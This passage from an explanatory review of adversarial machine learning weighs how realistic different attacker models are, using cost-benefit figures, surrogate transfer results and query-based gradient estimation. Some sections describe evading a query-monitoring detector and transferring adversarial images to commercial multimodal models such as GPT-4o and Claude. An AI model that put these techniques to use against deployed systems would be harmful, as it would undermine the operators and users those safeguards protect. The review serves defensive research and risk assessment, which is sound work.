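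### Access to a production system

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, offer a more general checklist. Using machine learning platforms at Uber and Google as references, they list 15 components of a production system, from the raw data store to the service that monitors the model's performance. They then define 11 kinds of access, the broadest of which covers the whole pipeline. Other attackers can reach the model, its predictions, or one kind of data, such as raw, training, labelled or validation data. Some can only query the model for scores or decisions, use data similar to the training set, or manipulate what a sensor records, for example by placing an object in front of a camera.

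They also worked out what common attacks require:

| Attack | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion using the model's gradient | The whole pipeline | Queries |
| Evasion by estimating the gradient | The general task | Queries that return scores or decisions |
| Evasion by transfer from a surrogate | The task and the statistical properties of the data | Similar data and very few queries |
| Poisoning using the model's gradient | The whole pipeline | Write access to data used in training, and queries |
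| Poisoning using a surrogate | The task and the statistical properties of the data | Write access to data used in training, similar data and very few queries |
| Model extraction | Some knowledge of the task, algorithm and data | Queries |

With a surrogate, the poisoner doesn't need to know the model, but still needs to get data into the training set. That may be harder in production than in an experiment that lacks production safeguards. Researchers typically train a model by hand on a fixed dataset. Production systems, as Bitton and colleagues describe them, check fresh data for anomalies, retrain on it automatically, and compare each new model with the old one before using it.

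### When realism is only asserted

Some papers don't derive their constraints this way. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) adopts label-only access because it is the standard setting for such attacks, and mentions an online service as an example. This makes the results comparable with earlier ones, but it doesn't establish that any particular service returns only labels. *Divided We Fall* (2025) dismisses full access to a model in one sentence, as unachievable for real-world attackers. That is wrong for open systems. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that perfect knowledge of such systems can be easy to acquire, and cite attacks on the driver-assistance program OpenPilot.

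A paper can also restrict its attacker in one respect and allow it a lot in another. In some model extraction attacks, called "data-free", the attacker trains the surrogate without real images and sends artificial ones to the target. Oliynyk and colleagues found that such attacks usually need millions of queries, while most experiments in their review used fewer than 50,000. The data-free attacks with millions of queries used at least 100 for every image in the target's training set, which comes to at least 5 million for CIFAR-10, a popular dataset with 50,000 training images. Some of these attackers also start with a publicly available image generator that was trained on real images.

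An attacker with no data and 5 million queries can't be ranked against one with real images and 50,000 queries, so the argument that success under constraints is the stronger finding doesn't favour either. Which is more realistic depends on the target. A cap on queries may rule out the data-free attack, and very unusual inputs may rule out the one that needs real images.

Similar exchanges occur in papers from 2026. In *GuidedRay* (2026), the attacker sees only labels and has a fixed number of queries, but starts with at least one image that the target already assigns to the class the attacker wants. Such an image is easy to find for an animal classifier, but an attacker targeting a face recognition gate would need a suitable photograph of someone the gate admits. The attacker in *Breaking TinyML* doesn't know the model's architecture, but knows that the model stores its numbers as 8-bit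 integers and can collect images like those used to train it. The paper defends the assumption about images with the example of a doorbell that detects people, a task for which public datasets exist.

*ADS-C* (2026), which proposes a defence against model extraction, gives its attacker unlabelled data from the same distribution as the target's training data. This makes the test harder for the defence, because the attacker's queries look like ordinary ones. But the paper limits its threat model to attackers who learn from the probabilities that the service returns. In its experiments, an attacker who uses only the labels does as well against the defended service as against the undefended one.

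A model's output can also give an attacker more information than the label "constrained" suggests. Some services return an explanation with each prediction, and some explanations reveal the gradient for that input. *SoK*, a September 2026 survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, argues that calling this access "black-box" understates what the attacker learns, even though the parameters remain hidden. The attacker in *JevBreak* likewise receives the probability of each possible answer. Someone who files a complaint with a company would seldom see those probabilities or be able to submit many drafts to find the wording that works best. Even a carefully described constrained attacker may therefore have more access than such a person.

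## The case that real attackers take the cheapest route

Worst-case testing and research on constrained attackers both start from what an attacker could do, while a third view starts from what an attacker would bother to do. By this standard, an attacker who knows almost nothing about the target can still be unrealistic if the attack takes months of expert work and a simpler one would achieve the same goal. Apruzzese and colleagues give this warning about the highly constrained attackers in some recent papers. They also found that the phishing pages that confused their commercial detector mostly relied on simple tricks like blurred or cropped logos.

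*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same reasoning to network intrusion detection. It considers the most practical attacks to be simple changes to traffic, which require neither knowledge nor queries. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks are burdensome in this field and achieve little.

### Benefit, cost and risk

Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include the attacker's and the defender's costs. The designer of a system first estimates how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost. A cheap attack with a large benefit is very likely, and an expensive one with a small benefit is unlikely. The designer then simulates the attack to measure the damage, combines damage with likelihood to get the risk, and weighs the risk against the cost of a countermeasure,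 including its upkeep. Action is justified if the risk is high and the countermeasure is cheap, unjustified if the risk is low and the countermeasure is expensive, and a "maybe" in other cases.

All the figures in this table are invented to make the method easier to follow, because the paper uses only ratings such as "high" and "low". The elaborate attack uses a surrogate model to compute changes to a phishing page, and the crude one blurs the logo.

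| Invented figures | Elaborate attack | Crude attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparing the attack | $10,500 | $100 |
| Share of pages that get through | 60% | 15% |
| Income from 500 pages, at $40 for each that gets through | $12,000 | $3,000 |
| Phisher's profit | $1,500 | $2,900 |
| Chance that phishers take up the attack this year | 5% | 90% |
| Damage to customers if they do | $2,000,000 | $500,000 |
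| Expected damage | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| Cost of a defence that stops the attack | $300,000 | $150,000 |

The phisher does better with the crude attack, even though 85% of its pages fail. The company should defend against the crude attack, because the defence costs $150,000 and the expected loss is $450,000. The elaborate attack would do four times as much damage, but defending against it would cost three times the expected loss.

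Both conclusions depend on the numbers. The elaborate attack earns an extra $18 per page, so it becomes the better choice once the phisher can use it on about 580 pages. The defence against it pays for itself if the chance of attack exceeds 15%. A company can estimate the cost of a defence from quotes and trials, but it may have little basis for judging whether the chance of attack is 5% or 15%.

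Researchers also tend to leave out people's time, the largest cost in the table's first row. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 57% of the papers they reviewed tried to measure the cost of an attack or defence, but these often overlooked human effort. Some multiplied the number of queries by the price of a commercial service and got totals of a few dollars. Query counts can be misleading. In one phishing competition, the winners used the fewest queries but took the longest.

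The attacker's gain may also differ from the defender's loss. Suppose ransomware gets past a malware detector and locks a customer's files. If the customer refuses to pay, the attacker gains nothing, but the customer still has to restore the files. The detector's vendor may lose nothing if its contract excludes liability, and may earn a fee for helping with the recovery. A vendor that weighs only its own costs may therefore decide against a defence that would be worth the money to its customers.

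### Facebook's four layers

Attackers also face more than one obstacle. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how Facebook stops spam. Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic image with a link. Facebook has four layers of defence, and the spammer has to get past all of them:

- **Automation:** Is a script or bot performing the action? This layer blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time.
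- **Access:** Did the account get its permission to post legitimately? Most malicious activity comes from fake or stolen accounts.
- **Activity:** Does the account behave like a normal user's, in how fast it acts and whom it contacts?
- **Application:** Does the content itself break the rules, for example on nudity or hate speech? The deep learning models that researchers usually attack are in this layer.

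A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer acted. If the access layer caught a fake account, changing the image won't help, but the spammer may spend days trying. The layers also share information. An account that looks suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block, may be allowed to post less often. A separate component then selects the response, which might be a ban, a check that the user is human, or no action for now. The same post can therefore get different responses at different times, for reasons the spammer doesn't control.

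One of the paper's reviewers objected that a spammer who uploads an image does much the same as millions of ordinary users. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that professional spammers have to post a lot, because few people buy fake sunglasses and a single post earns very little. Posting a lot usually requires automation, which makes spammers visible. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted that someone who posts rarely and imitates a normal user is harder to detect, but argued that this takes too much effort for too little money to be common.

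This argument works for spam because the profit per post is small. It applies less to someone who needs only one post to get through, such as a person spreading a false report just before an election. The case study also gives no figures for how much each layer stops.

### The Sophos exchange

In July 2022, Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, wrote on Twitter that robustness to adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) was not his team's first priority. He contrasted the simple malware detector that researchers imagine with the complex pipeline of a real one. Battista Biggio, who co-wrote the 2014 framework for threat models, tended to agree, but he thought an automated search through combinations of changes to a program might find blind spots even in a complex system.

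Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, asked why his team should prioritise this attack when many more common ones already got past detection. Biggio answered that defences are meant to make attacks harder, and that people should know that models don't learn what we expect them to. Berlin replied that cybercrime is a business, and that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks "with no obvious watermarks", not computing an adversarial example. He bet that if someone used most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within hours and the attacker would have to rewrite the tool.

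Biggio wrote that "it depends", because these are legitimate changes, such as adding sections to a file. He added that his group had meant to show that some designs, such as deep learning on a program's raw bytes, are much less secure than others, and never to bypass a real antivirus pipeline.

Apruzzese and colleagues, who reprint the exchange, think each side is right about a different kind of attacker. Berlin was talking about attacks at scale, while research papers usually imagine subtle ones. His bet is plausible for criminals who send the same kind of file to thousands of victims. In the invented example, the crude attack is more profitable than the elaborate one if the company recognises the elaborate one before its 580th page. But an intruder who wants to infect a single firm may finish before Sophos reacts, and Berlin offered no test of how quickly it would.

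### Defending more than the model

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers judge attacks too leniently and defences too strictly. They say reviewers accept attacks that assume generous access, but expect a defence to withstand every conceivable attack without help from the rest of the system. At two leading security conferences in 2023, they counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only 4 on defences. This imbalance is consistent with their argument, but without submission numbers we can't tell whether reviewers caused it.

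Their main example is a 2023 paper about a model that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the model perfectly and makes extra requests to disguise the one for the target record. With complete knowledge of the access log, the target request escaped detection in 77% of cases, and so did all the covering requests. With partial knowledge of the log, the target request escaped in 70% of cases and all the covering requests did in 25%.

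Eykholt and colleagues calculate that 30% of a week's log is about 24,700 requests, while a doctor with 20 patients a day would see 140. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts one request per patient and leaves out what the doctor learns from colleagues. Their stronger objection is that a nurse has no obvious way to obtain the detection model, and that asking for it would look suspicious. The attack would probably need help from the hospital's technical staff, who could bypass the detector altogether.

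Eykholt and colleagues also tested a defence outside the model. Query-based attacks usually send many similar inputs in a row, so a system can look for an attack while it is under way. The researchers attacked an image classifier already trained on adversarial examples, using a method that needs only the model's scores. Without monitoring, the attack succeeded on all 100 test images, after 72 queries on average. When a detector compared each query with the previous 50, the attack succeeded on only 13 images.

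The attacker then hid the attack among harmless queries. With 35 rounds of them between attack rounds, successes rose to 23, and with longer gaps almost every attack worked. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the attacker has to guess how far back the detector looks and pay for the extra queries. They also acknowledge that an attacker could get around the monitoring by training a surrogate on ordinary-looking queries and attacking that instead.

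An attacker could spread queries over many accounts, and to catch this the detector would have to compare inputs across all users. The detector raised no false alarms on about 132,000 images and voice commands from standard test collections. Real customers may trigger some, since people often upload several nearly identical photos.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) ask when a company should pay for a robust model, one that attackers can't easily fool. Training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

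Suppose the normal model is right on a share A of ordinary inputs, and the robust one on A − z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust one does as well on attacks as on anything else. The error rates are then

normal: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p  
robust: 1 − A + z.

Subtracting the second from the first gives Ap − z, so the robust model makes fewer errors only if z is less than Ap. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. This ignores the extra cost of training the robust model. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build one.

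The calculation treats all errors as equally costly, which the paper accepts is often unrealistic. A customer who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, whereas a fraudster moves it out of reach. If an error on an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same formula allows the robust model's accuracy to fall to about 86.3%. The share of attacks, p, can also change, because more criminals will try to fool a bank's model if they learn that it is easy.

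Raff and colleagues also rate attacks by how realistic they are for an average company. They call attacks that need perfect knowledge impractical, because anyone with that much access probably has an easier option. For instance, someone who can alter a medical scan undetected could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record. Copying a translation service is possible, but covering its 100 or more languages would mean repeating the attack for over 5,000 language pairs. Building a rival service might be no harder.

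But Raff and colleagues rate evasion with limited or zero knowledge as realistic. Their ratings are their own judgement, and the ones on evasion support the researchers who study constrained attackers. Raff and colleagues disagree with those researchers about the remedy. Before making the model robust, they would require customers to register with a credit card, add hand-written rules, or retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. They would also have people check a random sample of decisions so that the company can estimate p.

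They still recommend robust models when a break-in or leak has exposed the model or its data, or when customers receive the model itself and can take it apart. The antivirus product Cylance was distributed this way, and outsiders learned from it how to make malware look harmless. They also advise banks, governments and their suppliers, and companies whose models go into other companies' products to plan for robustness, because attackers have more to gain from attacking them.

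### Why low priority may not mean low risk

If companies with deployed systems worry little about these attacks, that is weak evidence that the attacks are rare, because interviews suggest that many companies don't know how often they happen. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. None monitored their models for such attacks, so a successful one could have gone unnoticed.

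Some participants misjudged their exposure. One believed that an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems to create adversarial examples, even though customers could query its models over the internet. Another thought general security measures would be enough to protect models trained on sensitive financial data, although a customer can sometimes extract such data through ordinary queries.

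Mink and colleagues also found obstacles within companies. Machine learning teams seldom worked with security teams, nobody was clearly responsible for protecting the models, and projects had little spare time. One participant, a defence contractor, estimated that the necessary experts would cost millions of dollars a year, and another said that a bank would not accept any loss of accuracy. These last two reasons fit the cost-driven model because they judge a defence's drawbacks too great, but the lack of knowledge and responsibility doesn't, because a company can't weigh a risk that nobody has assessed.

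Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern about these attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. Five of their 12 participants had come across vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, but the sample is tiny and a vulnerability doesn't show that an attack took place. Mink and colleagues recruited through a freelancing site, so their participants may not be typical either. The two studies give a reason to doubt that low concern means low risk, but they don't show that the risk is high.

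### Attackers with larger budgets, and cheaper attacks

State-backed attackers may not care about costs that would deter a criminal. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that measuring human effort makes little sense if an attacker has unlimited resources, but they want papers to state that assumption, since even states have limits. The cost-driven model can also cover such attackers if it assigns a higher value to success. Suppose a spy has one chance to send an official a phishing page, and the password is worth $50,000. At the success rates in the invented example, the elaborate attack is worth $30,000 on average and costs $10,500, while the crude one is worth $7,500 and costs $100. The spy gains more from the elaborate attack, even when using it for only one page.

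Costs also change. If a published tool cut the price of preparing the elaborate attack from $10,500 to $1,000, a phisher would need only 50 pages to make it the better choice, and AI agents that can do an expert's work could lower the price further. Some research also aims to weaken a deterrent that protects many deployed systems: a flagged query is far worse for the attacker than an accepted one, because it may lead to a ban. A standard attack that searches for the boundary between flagged and accepted inputs gets about half its queries flagged. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) moves the search further into the accepted region and corrects the attacker's calculations for the shift. Its method had a lower total cost than earlier attacks at every tested ratio between the cost of a flagged query and that of an accepted one.

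A low-effort attack may also target the model without using its gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to Apruzzese and colleagues by considering an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. This attacker needs less expertise, and gradient masking won't stop them.

Even if attacking models never gets easier, the alternatives may get harder. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort. They therefore want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, even companies that don't need it yet.

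## How much protection comes from keeping a system's details secret

A company that decides a robust model isn't worth it relies partly on attackers not knowing how its system works. But an attacker can build a substitute for the hidden system and develop attacks on that, so secrecy protects the company only to the extent that those attacks fail against the real system.

### Attacking through a surrogate

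A phisher who can't see the detector's parameters can't compute its gradient, but can compute the gradient of a surrogate model. They either train the surrogate on images they collect of phishing pages and harmless pages, or download a model trained for a similar task. They then use the surrogate's gradient to alter a phishing page until the surrogate rates it as harmless, publish the page and hope that the attack transfers to the real detector. This requires no queries, but a phisher who can query the detector may have it label the training images, so that the surrogate learns to copy the detector's behaviour.

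Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, estimated how much the attacker loses by using a surrogate. They measured success by the target's loss, meaning how wrong its output is. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at the original input, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss there. If the attacker makes a small change δ, the target's loss rises by about δ · g. An attacker who may make a change of length ε and knows only the surrogate will move in the direction of ĝ. The target's loss then rises by about

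ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knows the target will move along g itself, which makes the cosine 1 and the rise ε‖g‖. This is a first-order estimate: it treats the loss as a straight slope, which is accurate for small changes and for smooth models.

Suppose the cosine is 0.3. For a change of the same size, the attacker with the surrogate raises the loss by 30% as much as a fully informed attacker, and so needs a change 3.3 times as large to match the full rise. If ‖g‖ is 2 and a page gets through once the loss has risen by 0.5, the informed attacker needs a change of length 0.25 and the attacker with the surrogate needs 0.83. Secrecy therefore stops the attack if changes are limited to 0.5, but makes no difference if the limit is 1, because both attackers succeed.

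A cosine of 0.3 is also much better than guessing. In an image with 784 pixels, a random change typically has a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative, with the target's gradient. In a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels, the typical cosine is about 0.002.

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. The target and the surrogate were each trained on a different set of 5,900 images, and the attacker sent no queries. The more closely the two models' gradients aligned, the closer the transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a direct one. Attacks worked about as well when the surrogate was trained on only a fifth as many images. Simple, smooth surrogates usually did better than complex ones of the same type, because a complex model's loss has bumps that depend on its particular training images, and an attack may exploit a bump that the target doesn't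 have.

In some poisoning tests, an attack computed on a surrogate model did more damage than one computed on the target, because the surrogate was smoother and the search found a better solution on it. An attacker who knew the target could have used the same surrogate, so knowing less was not an advantage.

### Which missing knowledge hurts the attacker most

The attackers in those experiments always knew which features the target used. Suciu and colleagues also restricted that knowledge when they tested attacks along the dimensions of their FAIL model. In one set of tests, the attacker altered images of handwritten digits to make a neural network read them as a particular wrong digit. In the others, the attacker poisoned the training data of an image classifier or of Drebin, an Android malware detector, to make it misclassify one chosen image or app. The table gives the share of attacks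 that succeeded.

| What the attacker lacked | Evading the digit classifier | Poisoning the image classifier | Poisoning the malware detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Some of the features | 3–7% | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| The exact algorithm or architecture | 10–20% | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Some or all of the training data | 18–19% | 62–69% | 21–29% |

Missing features hurt the attacker most in two of the three cases. For digits, the attacker saw only images with a border cropped off. For malware, an attacker who knew a fifth of the features succeeded 3% of the time, and one who knew three-fifths succeeded 12% of the time.

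The first-order account helps explain this for evasion. A surrogate that lacks a feature has no gradient in that direction, so if the features the attacker knows account for a share s of the squared length of the target's gradient, the cosine between the two gradients can't exceed √s. When s is 9%, for example, the cosine is at most 0.3.

The surrogates also overestimated how often attacks would succeed. With incomplete features, the malware attackers' surrogates predicted success in 77% to 79% of cases. An attacker who gets no feedback from the target would discover the error only when the attack failed.

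Hiding the image classifier's architecture gave little protection against poisoning. The attack adds training images that the classifier treats as similar to the image the attacker chose, and Suciu and colleagues found that attackers could judge this similarity well with a smaller network. Using cropped images didn't weaken the attack much either, perhaps because the edges of a picture contain little information about its subject.

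The steep drops for evasion may partly reflect the attack that Suciu and colleagues used. It stops changing pixels as soon as the surrogate gives the desired wrong answer, which leaves little margin for differences between the surrogate and the target. Demontis and colleagues instead used the whole permitted change to make the surrogate as confident as possible in its error, because such attacks transfer better. Their attacker also had an easier goal, since the classifier only had to tell two digits apart and any error counted as a success.

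Limits on what the attacker could change also mattered. In attacks on images of digits, an attacker who could alter only the central 18% of the image succeeded in 4% of cases, compared with 34% for one who could alter 41%. An attacker who could alter 62% did as well as one who could alter the whole image.

Suciu and colleagues conclude that hiding features is a promising defence. But Kerckhoffs' principle requires that a system rely only on secrets that are easy to replace, and a company can't easily replace its feature list. An expert may also guess much of the list.

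### Mismatched data, architecture and class balance

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) began the work in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* after trying to test how robust large technology companies' models were. They had no idea how to train a suitable surrogate because they didn't know where the companies' data came from, which architecture the companies used, or how many examples of each class the models had learned from.

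To measure the effect of each mismatch, they collected images from Google and Bing for three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They trained 72 models with three architectures and four class ratios. Then they attacked every model with images computed on every other model for the same task. Including some simple image alterations, they ran 12,960 tests.

Using a different architecture from the target's hurt the attacker most, and many attacks across architectures almost always failed. Using a different data source had a smaller effect, which depended on the task. Class balance could matter a great deal. When a model was trained on four times as many pictures of women as of men, attackers could easily make it classify a man as a woman but had great difficulty doing the reverse. A malware detector trained mostly on harmless files may have the same weakness,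 because the attacker wants malware, the rare class, to be classified as harmless, the common one.

Alecci and colleagues also compared attacks computed on a surrogate with alterations that need no model, such as blurring an image or covering part of it with a black square. The simple alterations were more effective in about a quarter of the comparisons, mostly when the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture may therefore do best without a surrogate.

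In later tests on deepfake detectors, which try to recognise faces that AI has altered, attacks transferred much better between architectures. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, found that the strongest of three attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time when the surrogate and target were the same model, and 89.8% when they had different architectures. They suggest that deepfake detection is particularly vulnerable because it relies on faint traces in the image, which a small change can disrupt.

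They also report success rates of about 65% when the attacker and defender have different datasets, and conclude that attackers don't need the defender's data. Their experiment doesn't test this, because all the models were trained on the same dataset and only the attacked images came from another one. Success on those images was only 65.1% even when the surrogate was the target itself, so the drop came from the images and not from the attacker's lack of knowledge.

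### Transfer against commercial services

Researchers in a laboratory choose both the surrogate and the target, but Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked image recognition services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They combined different surrogates, training methods and attacks into 180 settings and used each setting to alter the same 200 pictures, which gave 36,000 images for recognising objects and another 36,000 for classifying people by gender. The object surrogates were trained on only about 5,000 pictures.

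On average, the object services misclassified 6.4% of the altered images at Alibaba, 7.1% at Amazon, 19.3% at Baidu and 23.2% at Google. An attacker who chose a setting at random could expect these rates. Simple methods that take a single step along the gradient raised the rate by about seven percentage points over the baseline attack, while some elaborate methods lowered it by about five. Mao and colleagues think the elaborate methods exploit details peculiar to the surrogate.

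They also tried random patterns, which raised or lowered each pixel value by a fixed amount. For each picture, they tested up to 1,000 patterns on the surrogate and stopped when one fooled it. Between 16.5% and 39.1% of the resulting images fooled the services, a higher rate than many of the gradient attacks achieved. So some of the success that researchers attribute to transfer may simply come from degrading the picture.

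The advice to choose a simple surrogate didn't hold up well in these tests. The most complex network Demontis and colleagues used had two hidden layers, and Mao and colleagues found that it recognised only about 15% of their objects correctly. Among larger networks, depth had no consistent effect. Three versions of one architecture, with 18, 34 and 50 layers, did equally well against the object services, while in another family the 16-layer version beat both shallower and deeper ones.

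Attackers without any feedback have done better in other settings. *DAmageNet* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) released 96,020 altered images that anyone could use without queries, and various models misclassified up to 90% of them. But those models were trained on ImageNet, the public dataset the altered images came from, so their training data was not secret.

A stronger example comes from attacks on commercial speech recognition products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) presents an attack that plays altered audio to a device without any information from it. It succeeded 52% of the time on average against Apple's Siri, Microsoft's Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and a product from the Chinese company iFlytek. The paper's second attack, which could see the target's final decisions, reached 100% against commercial speech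 services. The gap can't be attributed to feedback alone, because the second attack also sent its audio directly to online services instead of playing it aloud to a device.

### Why parameters matter little in membership inference

Keeping a model's parameters secret protects less against someone who wants to know whether a record was in the training data. Models tend to have a lower loss on records they were trained on, and an attacker who knows the correct label can often calculate the loss from the output. If a model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.99, its loss on that record is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. At a probability of 0.6, the loss is about 0.51. The attacker can guess that records with a loss below some threshold were in the training set, without computing a gradient.

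*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) compared simple attacks of this kind with an earlier attack that also used the gradient with respect to the parameters. Perfect knowledge of the model raised attack accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points on hospital records and 0.6 points on images. It raised accuracy by 5.8 points on shopping records, so parameters can still help. These figures compare particular attacks, and a better method might extract more from the parameters.

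*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) explains the small gap by citing a result that the optimal attack depends mainly on the loss. Knowing the algorithm may not help much either. *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (2018) found that attackers don't necessarily do better when they build their attack with the same type of model as the target. A company worried about this attack would do better to limit the probabilities it returns than to rely on keeping its parameters secret.

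### What public base models have changed

Many developers now start from a public base model, which someone else trained on a large general dataset, and adapt it to their own task. They can keep the adaptation secret, but an attacker can download the base model. Oliynyk and colleagues write that research on model extraction has overlooked such pre-trained models as part of the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who starts from one may need to learn much less from the target.

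A preliminary experiment in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) suggests how much it can help an attacker to have the model a target is built on. The paper studies AI agents that look at images and must respect a price limit. Altered images succeeded 82% of the time against CLIP, a public model trained to match images with captions, which many later systems use to process images. Against three other public image models, the rate was 39% to 52%. If the phishing detector processed page images with an unmodified copy of CLIP, a phisher could attack that part directly, even if everything after it was secret.

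If the company hides which base model it used, an attacker can still attack several candidates at once. In the same paper, images computed on one of two public models succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model, against OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose parameters are secret. Images computed on both models together succeeded 41% of the time, and adding two more models raised this only to 45%.

Gradient alignment may explain why using several surrogate models helps an attacker. Suppose the gradients of three surrogates each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the target's gradient, and the parts that don't match the target are unrelated to one another. Averaging the three gradients partly cancels those parts and raises the cosine similarity to about 0.48. Adding more surrogates helps less if they share the same errors, as models with similar training may.

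Other recent attacks on commercial models also start from public ones:

- *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) used one public model, ALBEF, to alter images so that other models would describe them wrongly. About 67% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. A basic attack in the paper's tests on matching images with captions fell from about 95% on ALBEF itself to between 22% and 34% on other public models, so much of the success depended on a method designed for transfer.
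- *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that plain transfer was less effective against commercial models because they differed more from the surrogates. For its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, it therefore combined three versions of CLIP and varied the images during the attack.
- *SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title reports a success rate of over 90% against three OpenAI models: GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

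These rates aren't directly comparable, because making a model misdescribe a picture is easier than making it do something specific. The targets are also no longer the companies' newest models. But the results show that keeping parameters secret doesn't by itself prevent attacks from transferring, even when the attacker's surrogates are much smaller than the target.

A surrogate can be useful even if it doesn't share a base with the target. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) attacked CLIP with queries that returned only labels. Using ordinary ImageNet classifiers as surrogates made the attack more effective, although their training was completely different from CLIP's. Mao and colleagues had more mixed results when they started their object surrogates from public ImageNet models. This lowered the services' overall error rate by about two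 percentage points, but raised the rate of the specific error the surrogate predicted by a similar amount.

### Removing one piece of knowledge at a time

None of these experiments shows how much keeping a particular detail secret protects a deployed system. Mao and colleagues attacked complete services, but couldn't compare their results with those of an attacker who knew the services' parameters. Suciu and colleagues made such comparisons, but on models they had built themselves, which lacked the other defences of a working system.

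The phishing detector's owner could combine the two approaches. One group of testers would attack the full system with complete knowledge of it. Each of the other groups would lack one thing, such as the parameters, the training data, the feature list, the identity of the base model or the preprocessing details. All groups would have the same goal and query budget. Each would design the best attack it could with what it knew, because a low success rate might otherwise reflect a method that didn't suit the group's knowledge. The owner would also have to repeat the test with different limits on how much the page may change, because an attacker with a poor surrogate may succeed once larger changes are allowed.

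The owner would then need to remove some pieces of knowledge together, since one can substitute for another. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers with complete knowledge get 90% of pages through. They manage 88% without the training data, 87% without the identity of the base model, and only 30% without both. Removing one piece at a time makes each secret look worthless, yet an attacker who learns either one gains almost as much as from learning both. Five pieces of knowledge have 32 possible combinations, but the owner could start with complete knowledge and the five single removals, then test the ten pairs.

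## How far a limit on queries holds an attacker back

An attacker who can send inputs to a system and watch the responses may not need the details its owner keeps secret. The owner can make this harder by allowing fewer queries or by returning less information with each response. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, defined three settings for attacks on image classifiers:

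- **Query-limited:** The attacker sees the probability of every class but can send only so many queries. One reason may be money. ClarifAI's nudity detector cost at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400.
- **Partial information:** The attacker sees scores for only the top few classes, or just for the top one. Google's Cloud Vision service worked this way.
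- **Label-only:** The attacker sees the top label, or a ranked list of labels, without any scores. Google Photos tagged its users' pictures like this.

In all three settings, the attacker wants the classifier to give a particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of skiers.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the model's gradient by making small changes to the image and watching how the score moves. The obvious method is to nudge each number in the image up and down in turn, which takes two queries per number. The images in these tests had 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers, so a single gradient would take 536,406 queries.

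Ilyas and colleagues instead change all the numbers at once in a random direction u, and query the image on both sides, at x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small step size. After n such pairs, the estimate of the gradient is

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ,

where P is the probability of the class the attacker wants. A direction that changes the score a lot gets a large weight, and one that makes no difference gets none.

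Suppose an image has only two pixels, the true gradient is (0.4, 0.2), the current probability of "dog" is 0.30 and σ is 0.1. The attacker tries two directions:

| Direction u | P(x + σu) | P(x − σu) | Difference | Difference times u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 | (0.12, 0.12) |
| (1, −1) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.04 | (0.04, −0.04) |

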